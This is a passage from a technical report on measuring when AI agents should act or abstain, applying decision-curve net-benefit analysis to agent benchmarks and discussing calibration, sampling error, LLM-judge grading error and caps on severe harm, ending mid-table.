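*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that 12 versions of small open models became very cautious without following the threshold. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who tested only one threshold could easily have mistaken the high abstention rate for careful weighing of the stakes.

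Unlike most of the others, the clinical study on diabetes risk varied which error was worse. Its prompts used 11 cost ratios and three phrasings. A model should output "high" more often when missing a case becomes worse, and "low" more often when a false alarm becomes worse. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing shifted correctly in both directions, and both were larger models with the original phrasing. In most of the others, a larger number shifted the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it described. Evaluators could run this check on agents by sometimes making a needless abstention the worse error.

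| Study | Models | Stakes in the prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Four frontier models from 2025 | Credit for abstaining, at four levels | More abstention at higher thresholds, but not enough |
| Kumaran and colleagues | GPT-4o and three open models | Confidence threshold, from 0 to 100% | More abstention, often at the wrong points |
| *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* | Ten models, small and large | Penalty, from 0.1 to 100 | Almost none |
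| *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* | 12 versions of small open models | Credit for abstaining | Almost none, or in the wrong direction |
| *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* | Four open models | Relative cost of two errors, 11 ratios | Correct in two of 12 combinations |

The studies' designs differ too much to show why the results disagree. Larger models may do better, and it may help to tell the model to estimate its confidence first and then compare it with the threshold, as Kumaran and colleagues did. Reasoning isn't sufficient, since some reasoning models ignored the penalties. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026 or an agent that takes commit actions. For now, an evaluator has to test whether an agent adapts to stated stakes.

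### Training for confidence targets

Earlier efforts to train one model to follow many confidence targets failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* attributes this partly to a common training method that compares the rewards for several attempts at the same question and divides the differences by their spread. If the model answers wrongly in some attempts and abstains in the rest, this division makes the training signal the same whether the penalty for an error is 1 or 9. The model therefore learns little about how the targets differ.

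The paper's method leaves out the division. It multiplies the rewards at target t by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training, to keep the very large penalties at high targets from dominating. This scales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change the right decision at each target.

With this training, a four-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions at a target of 10%, and on about 49% at a target of 90%. The accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, so the model still answered too often to reach the 90% target.

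The paper compares direct training with applying an external threshold to a model that has learned to report its confidence. The score is the average of net benefit × (1 − t) over ten targets t from 0 to 90%. The external threshold scored higher with four billion parameters (0.235 to 0.214), but direct training scored higher with 30 billion (0.261 to 0.236). On a set of short factual questions, both methods scored below zero at both sizes, so never answering would have been better on average.

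Training can also produce behaviour that fails outside the training conditions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes a model trained on examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when it was asked to keep its reply to a few words. Evaluators should therefore test a trained agent at new thresholds and with new wordings.

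### Misjudged probabilities and misweighed costs

An agent can act at the wrong times because it misjudges how likely it is to be right, or because it weighs the consequences wrongly. Suppose an airline receives 100 payment requests. Sixty of the payments are 98% likely to be right, 25 are 80% likely and 15 are 40% likely. An ideal agent knows these probabilities and applies the correct threshold. An insensitive agent also knows them, but pays whenever a payment is more likely to be right than wrong, regardless of the stakes. An overconfident agent applies the correct threshold but takes the probabilities to be 99.5%, 95% and 60%. Their expected net benefits are as follows.

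| w | Threshold t | Ideal agent | Insensitive agent | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | −5.35 | −0.60 |

At w = 9, the insensitive and overconfident agents make the same 25 doubtful payments, so only the other rows distinguish the two faults. The insensitive agent's curve is the straight line of fixed behaviour. It matches the ideal curve while w is between about 0.7 and 4, then falls further below it as w rises. The overconfident agent loses much less than the insensitive agent at w = 99 because it withholds more payments as the stakes rise.

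The faults can also cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent that overestimates every probability by the same amount behaves as if its threshold were lower by that amount. If it overestimates by ten percentage points and applies a threshold of 85%, it will make the right decisions for a threshold of 75%. Mixtral 8x7B had both faults. It estimated its own accuracy at 97%, which was far too high, and had one of the most cautious implicit thresholds.

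To separate faults in an agent's probabilities from faults in how it uses them, an evaluator can run the agent with the stakes in the prompt, then apply an external threshold to its stated probabilities on the same tasks. If the external threshold does better, the agent was not using those probabilities well. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* made this comparison on the hard exam. At penalties of 10 or more, the external threshold raised GPT-5-nano's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.517 to −0.169. The remaining shortfall below zero comes from the stated probabilities, because never answering scores zero and a rule that used accurate probabilities would do no worse than that on average.

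This comparison is imperfect because a model's stated confidence may not be what drives its decisions. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence and confidence calculated from the model's output probabilities were only weakly correlated, and that each helped predict when the model would abstain.

The evaluator can then recalibrate the probabilities by replacing each one with the success rate observed at that level on other tasks. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, this raised the average net benefit of an external threshold of 75% from about −0.40 to 0.05. However, an adjustment fitted to one set of questions could do worse than never answering when applied to another set. The same could happen when an agent starts to receive new kinds of requests.

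Recalibration also can't add information that the probabilities lack. In the same paper, training one model to give better-calibrated confidence led it to give 29% for almost every answer in two of three runs. The model was less overconfident than before, but its confidence was useless for choosing which questions to answer.

Sometimes a model has useful information that its decisions don't reflect. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten models' internal signals partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that used these signals was right about whether to answer or abstain 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own leanings were. An operator might get a similar improvement from an external rule without retraining the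 agent. If the signals are poor, the agent needs better evidence, such as another look at the customer's booking before it pays.

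## A worked example with published agent results

If an agent behaves the same way at every threshold, an evaluator needs only two rates to draw its decision curve: how often the agent acts when it should, and how often it acts when it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* publishes both for 17 models. The net benefits and break-even points below are new calculations from those rates, since the paper doesn't calculate net benefit. The example shows how the method works, not which agent is best today, because developers have since released newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.

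### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, including a file system, a shop's order records and a travel booking system. Each pair has a should-act task and a should-abstain task, which differ by one change to the request, the data or the tools. In one should-act task, the user asks the agent to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The should-abstain version leaves out the booking code. Because the inbox contains several boarding passes, the agent would have to guess which one the user means.

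The pairs cover eight reasons to abstain. Five of them are visible before the agent starts work: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, contradictory requirements, a drastic action that the user hasn't justified, and a missing tool. The other three, which account for 97 of the pairs, emerge only during the task. A necessary tool may keep failing, two sources may conflict, or the agent may come across a warning, such as a tag telling it not to delete a file.

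In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something. A program checks whether the agent called the relevant commit tools, and a language model judges from the agent's final message whether it abstained. The agent passes only if both results are correct. In the other 132 pairs, the user wants a report or an analysis, so whether the agent passes depends only on the language model's judgment.

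The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random scores at most 25% on average.

Language models generated the tasks and environments, starting from instructions in eight older benchmarks. Three of the researchers then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated between 94% and 98% of them as well designed.

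### What the agents did

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Thirteen of the 17 models scored below 50%. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the should-act tasks and 59.1% of the should-abstain tasks. Only Opus did better on the should-abstain tasks than on the should-act tasks.

An agent should be more careful when a mistake would change something than when it would only produce a wrong report. But on tasks where an agent should abstain, average accuracy was 58.5% when the task involved a change and 61.8% when it didn't, which was not a significant difference.

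In the three categories where the problem emerges during the task, 74% of failures came after a tool result had already revealed it, so most of these failures can't be explained by the agent missing the problem, either.

### Net benefit from two rates

The general formula for an agent's net benefit becomes simple if the agent never escalates and its failures on should-act tasks do no harm:

NB = (1 − q) × act accuracy − q × (1 − abstain accuracy) × w.

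Here act accuracy is the pass rate on should-act tasks, and abstain accuracy is the pass rate on should-abstain tasks. Vickers and colleagues write the clinical formula the same way, with sensitivity in place of act accuracy, specificity in place of abstain accuracy and prevalence in place of 1 − q.

Dividing by 1 − q doesn't change the ranking of the agents, and it leaves only one unknown:

NB/(1 − q) = act accuracy − (1 − abstain accuracy) × v, where v = w × q/(1 − q).

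The fraction q/(1 − q) is the number of should-abstain tasks for every should-act task. If the two kinds are equally common, v equals w. If one task in 20 is a should-abstain task, v is w/19.

| Model | Act accuracy | Abstain accuracy | NB/(1 − q) | Best option when v is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 0.917 − 0.564v | below 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 0.905 − 0.346v | 0.06 to 1.03 |
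| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 0.765 − 0.210v | 1.03 to 3.6 |
| Never act | 0% | 100% | 0 | above 3.6 |

None of the other 14 models is the best option at any value of v. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, came third on paired accuracy, but at every value of v its line is below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus or both. Gemini 3.1 Pro is worse than never acting when v is above 2.6, and Gemini 3 Flash is worse than never acting when v is above 1.6.

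Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus have almost the same paired accuracy, and their lines cross at almost exactly v = 1. This is not a coincidence. In any set of pairs,

act accuracy + abstain accuracy − 1 = share of pairs with both tasks right − share with both wrong.

The left-hand side is NB/(1 − q) at v = 1, which is also the Youden index. The first term on the right is paired accuracy. For these two models, both tasks are wrong in about 4% of pairs, so paired accuracy is close to a net benefit with v fixed at 1. The tie therefore means that the two agents are about equally useful to someone whose v is 1, but not necessarily to someone with a different v.

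### Why the base rate matters

The researchers designed the benchmark to have equal numbers of should-act and should-abstain tasks. In real use, most requests may be reasonable. The table gives the net benefit of the three agents if 50% of tasks are should-abstain tasks, as in the benchmark, and if only 5% are.

| w | Flash, q = 50% | 3.1 Pro, q = 50% | Opus, q = 50% | Flash, q = 5% | 3.1 Pro, q = 5% | Opus, q = 5% |
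|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | −0.39 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 9 | −2.08 | −1.10 | −0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 19 | −4.90 | −2.83 | −1.61 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 60 | −16.46 | −9.93 | −5.92 | −0.82 | −0.18 | 0.10 |

At w = 9, all three agents do worse than never acting if half the tasks are should-abstain tasks. If only 5% are, all three are useful, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best. The agents are the same in both cases, but in the second they get fewer requests on which they could go wrong, so their mistakes do less total harm.

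The break-even values of w change in the same proportion as (1 − q)/q.

| Base rate q | Opus overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro at w = | Gemini 3.1 Pro falls below zero at w = | Opus falls below zero at w = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.03 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 10 | 15 |
| 5% | 19.6 | 50 | 69 |
| 1% | 102 | 259 | 361 |

If an operator knows only that a wrong act does ten times as much harm as a right act does good, they can't choose between the two agents from the benchmark, because the choice also depends on the base rate. Opus is better at a base rate of 20%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at 5%.

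Medical researchers have the same problem with case-control studies, in which they choose how many people with the disease to include. Rousson and Zumbrunn point out that the true prevalence must then come from another source, typically the literature. For example, in *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, 33.8% of the sample had sepsis, compared with a realistic 5% to 15% in emergency departments, and the researchers acknowledge that this inflated their model's net benefit. A benchmark of equal pairs probably understates net benefit, because it contains too many tasks on which the agent can do harm.

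Rousson and Zumbrunn also correct each patient's predicted probability for the true prevalence before comparing it with the threshold. Agents' probabilities need a similar correction if an operator applies a threshold outside the agent. Suppose that on equal pairs a calibrated agent gives a request an 80% chance of being valid, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of real requests are invalid, valid ones are 19 times as common as invalid ones, so the odds become 76 to 1 and the probability is 98.7%. With a threshold of 95%, the agent would wrongly hold back unless someone made this correction. (It assumes that valid and invalid requests in real use resemble those in the benchmark.)

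Cost curves are a type of plot that machine learning researchers have for cases where the base rate is unknown. *Elaboration on Two Points* describes how they combine the costs of the two errors and the frequencies of the two classes into one quantity on the horizontal axis. Each classifier then becomes a straight line. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares cost curves with decision curves and notes that cost curves were developed for classifiers in general. An agent benchmark could similarly plot NB/(1 − q) against v. Each operator would then calculate v from their own w and q and look up the best agent.

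### Finding the base rate in use

The base rate depends heavily on the job. In the earlier airline example, 30% of payment requests are invalid, so Opus would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro at a w of about 2.4. A programming agent may have a much lower base rate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. If every refusal marked an action that the agent should not take, q would be 3% and Opus would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro at a w of about 33.

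That figure is only a rough guide. As Anthropic says, approving requests can become a habit, so users may approve some actions they should refuse. The requests also concern single actions, while AgentAbstain's rates are for whole tasks. An operator would do better to take a random sample of real requests, have careful staff decide which ones the agent should decline, and use the share it should decline as q.

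The operator also needs to compare the agents with human staff. Suppose that q is 5%, that staff make no mistakes, and that escalating a request to them costs 0.3 of the benefit of a right act. Always escalating then has a net benefit of 0.65. Gemini 3.1 Pro beats this when w is below about 12, and Opus does when w is below about 7. Opus overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro at a w of 19.6, but both are worse than the staff there, so the choice between them doesn't matter. If staff time costs twice as much, the limits rise to about 29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 for Opus, and Opus is the best choice when w is between 19.6 and about 36.

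### The same model with other instructions

The researchers also tested whether a few sentences in the prompt could make agents more careful. A strict version told the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and to refuse or ask a question if it wasn't. The table compares it with the usual prompt for two of the models. (The baseline rates differ slightly from those above because the researchers calculated them on a slightly different set of valid runs.)

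| Model and prompt | Act accuracy | Abstain accuracy | Paired accuracy | Falls below zero at v = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, usual | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 7.9 |

The strict prompt raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy above that of every model with its usual prompt. This test probably favours the strict prompt, because the researchers wrote the prompt knowing which problems the benchmark contains.

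For Opus, paired accuracy fell, and the researchers conclude that the prompt made the model overshoot. That is true at v = 1, but the strict version has the higher net benefit when v is above 1.4, which at a base rate of 5% means a w above about 27. An operator whose agent could do that much damage should prefer the strict version despite its lower paired accuracy.

The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the prompt. When the researchers ran Opus with different software, its act accuracy fell to 69.5%, its abstain accuracy rose to 92.2%, and its line stayed above zero until v reached 8.9, up from 3.6. The model also ran through a different provider's service, which may account for some of the change. A decision curve therefore describes a model together with its prompt and software, and an operator who changes the prompt or the software needs a new curve.

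### What the calculation assumes

The formula treats a failed should-act task as harmless, which is often reasonable because many of these failures are needless abstentions. For example, Opus abstained on 18.8% of should-act tasks and failed about 24% in all. But agents probably made some harmful errors, such as transferring the wrong amount, on tasks they passed.

At a low base rate, even a few such errors matter. Suppose each agent botches 1% of the should-act tasks that the benchmark counts as passed, and a botched task is as bad as a wrong act. This hardly changes the results at q = 50%, but at q = 5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro falls below zero at a w of about 32 instead of 50, and Opus at about 36 instead of 69. Out of 100 tasks at q = 5%, Opus would botch about one valid request and wrongly carry out about one invalid request, so the errors the benchmark misses would do almost as much harm as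 those it counts. The ranking could then depend on w and q separately, so v would no longer be enough to determine it. Comparing the final state of each environment with the correct one would show how common these errors are.

The formula also counts every failed should-abstain task as a wrong act. This is too harsh, because an agent also fails if it stops without saying why, which does no harm. This happened in 16.6% of should-abstain runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6.9% for Opus. Much of Opus's apparent advantage in caution therefore comes from explaining why it stopped.

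*AgentAbstain* also reports abstain accuracy with full credit for these silent halts, which raises it to 82.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86.1% for Opus. Their lines then cross at a v of about 4 instead of 1, and fall below zero at a v of 5.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5.5 for Opus. At q = 5%, Opus would overtake Gemini 3.1 Pro only at a w of nearly 80.

By that point, however, Kimi K2.5 would be better than both models if its silent halts received full credit. It came 16th out of 17 on paired accuracy, but 37.6% of its should-abstain runs were silent halts. Crediting them in full raises its abstain accuracy to 90.6% and makes it the best option when v is between about 3.3 and 6.8. Kimi also fails more than a third of should-act tasks, so some of these halts may come from an inability to finish rather than from caution, though they would still prevent the harmful action.

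Half the pairs involve no change to the environment. In those pairs, an agent that fails the should-abstain task gives the user an unreliable report. That can do harm, but it isn't a commit action and probably needs a different weight. To draw a curve for commit actions, an evaluator would need each model's results on the 131 pairs that involve a change, with a count of the runs in which a wrong action went through.

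Finally, the published rates are macro-averages, which give each of the eight reasons for abstaining equal weight. In real use, those reasons won't be equally common, and the agents have different weaknesses. When a necessary tool kept failing, Opus abstained correctly in 96% of the pairs whose should-act task it had passed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 60%. When a tool was missing from the start, both abstained in every such pair, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed more pairs overall (97% to 80%). An operator whose tools often fail therefore has more reason to choose Opus than the averages suggest.

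To allow for this, the evaluator can give each kind of problem j its own base rate, abstain accuracy and weight:

NB = (1 − q) × act accuracy − Σ qⱼ × (1 − abstain accuracyⱼ) × wⱼ,

where the base rates qⱼ add up to q. This requires abstain accuracy for each category and a sample of real requests sorted by type of problem. The benchmark has only 30 to 39 pairs per category, so these rates would be even less certain than the averages over all 263 pairs.

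## Sampling error, grading error and rare severe harm

The curves so far don't account for error in the observed rates. A different sample of tasks would have given different rates, and a different grader might have judged the same runs differently. Because the harm-to-benefit ratio w multiplies the share of wrong acts, it also multiplies any error in that share.

### Acting on an uncertain difference

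Clinical researchers disagree about what this uncertainty should change. In their 2023 article on confidence intervals, Vickers and colleagues argue that doctors should choose the option with the highest expected net benefit, whatever its p-value. In their example, a model tested on 600 men has a net benefit of 0.1674 at a threshold of 10%, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying every man. That difference is equivalent to sparing 9 men in 100 a biopsy without missing any cancers. But the p-value is 0.058, so a researcher who insisted on the usual cutoff of 0.05 would call the model unproven.

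They compare this to choosing between two buses to a train station. One arrives on time on 70% of trips and the other on 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The traveller has to take one of them, so it makes sense to take the one with the better record. Insisting on statistical significance would also require very large studies. At a threshold of 7.5%, the biopsy study would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough.

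Kerr, Marsh and Janes argued in a 2019 editorial that policy makers need some measure of uncertainty, especially when the current policy is to treat no one. Vickers and colleagues object that the editorial has no worked example. But Vickers, Cronin and colleagues had themselves suggested in 2008 that intervals might help when a result would change a well-accepted practice.

Cruz and Korthauer (2023) explain in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* that the current policy might matter because replacing an established practice too early can have irrecoverable costs. A risk-neutral reader would still switch to the option with the best estimate and treat the uncertainty as a reason for more research, while a risk-averse reader would wait for that research before switching.

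### What more testing is worth

Vickers and colleagues would use value-of-information analysis to decide whether more research is worthwhile. Its basic quantity is the expected value of perfect information:

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB].

The first term is the average net benefit if someone could learn the true values before choosing. The second is the expected net benefit of the best choice available now.

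Given the published difference and its p-value of 0.058, the biopsy model has a roughly 97% chance of being better than biopsying every man, assuming a normal distribution and no earlier evidence. The expected value of perfect information is only about six true positives per 100,000 men. The p-value is therefore a poor reason to reject the model.

The result can be very different for an agent. Suppose an agent acts rightly on 80% of requests and w is 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that its rate of wrong actions is 0.01% of requests and a 10% chance that it is 0.2%. Its net benefit is 0.7 in the first case and −1.2 in the second, for a probability-weighted average of 0.51. An operator who had to choose today between this agent and never acting should choose the agent.

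An operator who knew the true rate would use the agent only in the first case and would average 0.63 per request. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.12 per request, or 12,000 right acts over 100,000 requests. Holding back 1,000 requests for more testing loses about 510 right acts on average, so even an imperfect test could be worth the delay.

The bus argument assumes that the traveller can't wait. A doctor with a patient in the room can't wait either, but staff can often keep handling requests while a new agent works in a simulation, so waiting is another option with its own expected net benefit. The concern of Kerr, Marsh and Janes applies better to irreversible actions, because the usual policy before an agent is introduced is that it doesn't act at all. A significance test is still the wrong way to decide, since it ignores the number of future requests, the losses from delay and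 w. Vickers and colleagues' rule is the better guide when the operator can't wait or can easily reverse mistakes.

### When a test finds no harm

If an agent does no harm in a test, its observed net benefit equals its share of right acts at every w, so even a single run could give a perfect score. The *expected* net benefit is lower because it includes harm that the test was too short to reveal.

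If the true rate of wrong acts is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the "rule of three", a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n. With no wrong acts in 263 runs (the number of should-abstain tasks in AgentAbstain), the true rate could still be as high as about 1.1%. At w = 1,000, the harm from that rate would cancel the benefit of about 11 right acts per task.

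Now suppose the agent acts rightly on 80% of tasks. To show with 95% confidence that its net benefit is positive at w = 1,000, the operator needs

0.8 > 1,000 × 3/n,

or about 3,750 runs without a wrong act. The table gives the number of runs for other ratios, and for tests in which the agent makes one or two wrong acts.

| w | No wrong acts | One wrong act | Two wrong acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 375 | 593 | 787 |
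| 1,000 | 3,750 | 5,930 | 7,870 |
| 10,000 | 37,500 | 59,300 | 78,700 |

Clinical studies also need more data at higher thresholds. In an example from *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, estimating standardised net benefit to a given precision takes 38 patients at a threshold of 10% and several hundred at 30%.

An evaluator can use fewer runs by testing mainly on should-abstain tasks. If these make up 5% of real requests and the agent can do harm only on them, about 190 clean runs on such tasks are enough at w = 1,000. But an agent can also do harm by mishandling a valid request, and the evaluator needs a separate test on should-act tasks to rule that out.

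Resampling the results, a common way to calculate confidence intervals, fails when no run in the test did harm. No resample will contain a harmful run either, so the interval for the harm rate has zero width. Cruz and Korthauer found a similar problem in data on heart attack patients, where the resampled intervals for net benefit collapsed to zero at high thresholds.

Their Bayesian method avoids the problem by combining the data with a prior distribution. If the prior treats every harm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected rate after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). The agent's expected net benefit at w = 1,000 then becomes positive after about 1,250 runs. This is a third of the number needed for 95% confidence, but the figure depends on the prior. An operator with good evidence from similar agents could justify a more favourable prior and a shorter test.

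The amount of evidence needed can also depend on the loss from a wrong deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) defines L as the loss from deploying an unsafe model divided by the loss from delaying a safe one. If L is 100, deployment is worthwhile only when the model is at least 99% likely to be safe. This is a threshold probability for the model as a whole. If the evaluator initially considers harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely, reaching that threshold takes about 9,200 prompts without harm.

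Tests that try to provoke harm can need far fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team of testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, that single campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with a harm rate of 0.1%. However, measuring the team's success rate requires a model that is known to be unsafe. The result also doesn't show how often the agent would do harm in ordinary use, which is the rate needed to calculate net benefit.

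### Repeated runs of one task

Running each task several times provides less information than running more tasks. If an agent misreads a refund policy once, it will probably misread it again, and a task that contains no trap will stay harmless however often the agent repeats it.

Li and colleagues' benchmark of office requests has 110 tasks with five attempts each. If an agent did no harm in any of the 550 attempts, and the attempts were independent, the upper limit on its harm rate would be 0.55%. If the agent always behaved the same way on a given task, there would be only 110 independent cases and the limit would be 2.7%.

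The usual correction for intermediate cases divides the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 550 attempts are worth about 183 and the limit is 1.6%. Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation when harm is rare, and recommends modelling the correlation directly. The same problem arises when a benchmark generates many tasks from one template. With 25 tasks per template, even a correlation of 0.1 removes about 70% of the information.

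The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts prompts or responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2, an early model, gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, but the report didn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users because they receive individual responses.

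When a test finds some harm, the evaluator can calculate an interval by resampling whole tasks. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) does this with 162 tasks, keeping all runs of a task together. To compare two agents, the evaluator should resample the same tasks for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their curves. A sample of unusually hard tasks lowers both curves, so the difference is often more certain than either curve.

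### Grading error

Even a very long test can't correct a faulty grader. Let f be the true rate of wrong acts. If the grader detects a share d of them and wrongly flags a share a of the other runs, the measured rate is

df + a(1 − f).

Net benefit subtracts w times the share of runs flagged as harmful. At w = 100, wrongly flagging 1% of runs subtracts 1, which is the most that acting correctly on every task can add. If the true harm rate is 0.1%, about ten of every eleven flagged runs will be false alarms.

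Many evaluators use language models as judges, and these judges' error rates are often well above 1%. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that they misclassify 9% to 24% of runs by agents that operate phones. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested five automatic judges on runs without any faults. Two flagged no runs, one flagged 1%, one flagged 33%, and one flagged every run. For the two that flagged none, the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate is 4%, so at w = 100 their false alarms could subtract as much as four units.

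False alarms can greatly outnumber misses. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), human annotators checked a judge's verdicts on 855 responses from office assistants with memory. The judge missed only 2 of the 177 unsafe responses but flagged 112 safe ones. In one case, it flagged the assistant for revealing information about a patient whom the response never mentioned. The unsafe rate was 34% according to the judge and 21% according to the annotators. At w = 10, this difference alone would lower net benefit by 1.3.

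A judge can also miss harm because it has too little information. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (2026), a judge that read only the record of the agent's actions and messages found 53% of confirmed harms in two test environments. Adding the verdicts of a second judge, which inspected the files and data the agent had changed, raised this to 94%. Relying on the first judge alone would leave out almost half of the penalty for wrong acts. But combining the two judges also combines their false alarms, which could cause more error than the misses when harm is rare.

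Graders also make mistakes about whether an agent succeeded. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had completed the task but the grader rejected its solution. In another 4.7%, the task was broken, such as one involving the battery percentage of a simulated computer that had no battery.

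The effect of such errors depends on how the evaluator scores failures. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 tasks, and 10.7% of those failures were actually successes. If a failure counts as zero, correcting the errors raises net benefit by about 0.04 at any w. If every failure counts as a wrong act, the same correction raises it by more than 4 at w = 100. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how often benchmarks record a harmful run as a success.

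Human grading is also imperfect. Two groups of reviewers in the audit agreed on 86% of the 104 runs that both checked, though these included all the runs on which two language models had disagreed.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured miss rate to correct the reported result instead of merely publishing it alongside. Solving the formula above for f gives

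f = (measured rate − a)/(d − a).

If the judge flags 1.5% of runs, detects 90% of wrong acts and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the true rate of wrong acts is about 0.56%. If the false-alarm rate is 1.4%, the true rate is only 0.11%. At w = 100, the penalty would fall from 0.56 to 0.11, so the correction is useful only with precise estimates of the judge's error rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that these rates can depend on the runs the judge reads, so an estimate from one agent may be wrong for another.

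When harm is rare, it is simpler to have people read every flagged run. If a judge flags 1% of 3,750 runs, they would read about 38. Ruling out harm that the judge missed takes more reading. To show that fewer than 0.1% of the unflagged runs contain harm, people would have to read about 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no harm in any.

### Severe harm as a hard limit

Some researchers would keep severe harm out of the average, as Rabanser and colleagues do by excluding safety from their overall score. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to agents that configure computer networks. The simulated network already carries other customers' services, and a run counts as damage-free only if all of those services still work afterwards. The main safety score is the share of damage-free runs, so breaking one service in a run lowers the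 score as much as breaking fifty.

One reason for a hard limit is the moral objection to offsetting one person's harm with benefits to others. A second, statistical reason is that a single severe error can reverse the ranking of two agents. In a test of 3,750 runs, one such error lowers net benefit by 0.27 at w = 1,000.

However, a zero-harm rule also needs a tolerated probability, because no finite test can show that the probability of harm is zero. Bracciale and colleagues call damage a "zero-tolerance property", but they set the target at a probability of about 1 in 100,000, in line with the reliability that telephone companies expect. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent meets this target would take about 300,000 runs without damage.

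Bracciale and colleagues' pilot had between 4 and 20 runs for each combination of task and interface, and none did any damage. Even if all 88 runs were independent and equally risky, the upper limit on the rate of damage would be 3.3%, more than 3,000 times the target. They attribute the absence of damage partly to the network, which keeps customers' services separate. The same agents might do damage where services share settings.

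The damage-free rate alone also doesn't show whether an agent is useful. On one task in the pilot, an agent that typed raw commands failed all six times and an agent with a more structured interface succeeded all six times, yet both had a perfect damage-free rate.

Another weakness of a rule that only requires a test without harm is that a developer can improve the odds of passing by testing less. By Kaur's calculation, a model that does harm 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing a test of 520 prompts but only a 12% chance of passing one of 2,100. A better rule requires the upper confidence limit on the harm rate to be below a set cap. A longer test then makes it easier for a safe agent to qualify.

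### Reporting a cap with a curve

An evaluator can report both in four steps:

1. Before testing, define severe harm and choose the cap and the confidence level.
2. Calculate the upper limit on each agent's rate of severe harm, allowing for repeated runs and grading errors.
3. Draw the curves using ordinary wrong acts only, and mark any agent that has not met the cap.
4. Beside each curve, state the most that severe harm could subtract, which is its weight times the upper limit.

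The following results are invented and assume independent runs and perfect grading.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4,000 | 4,000 |
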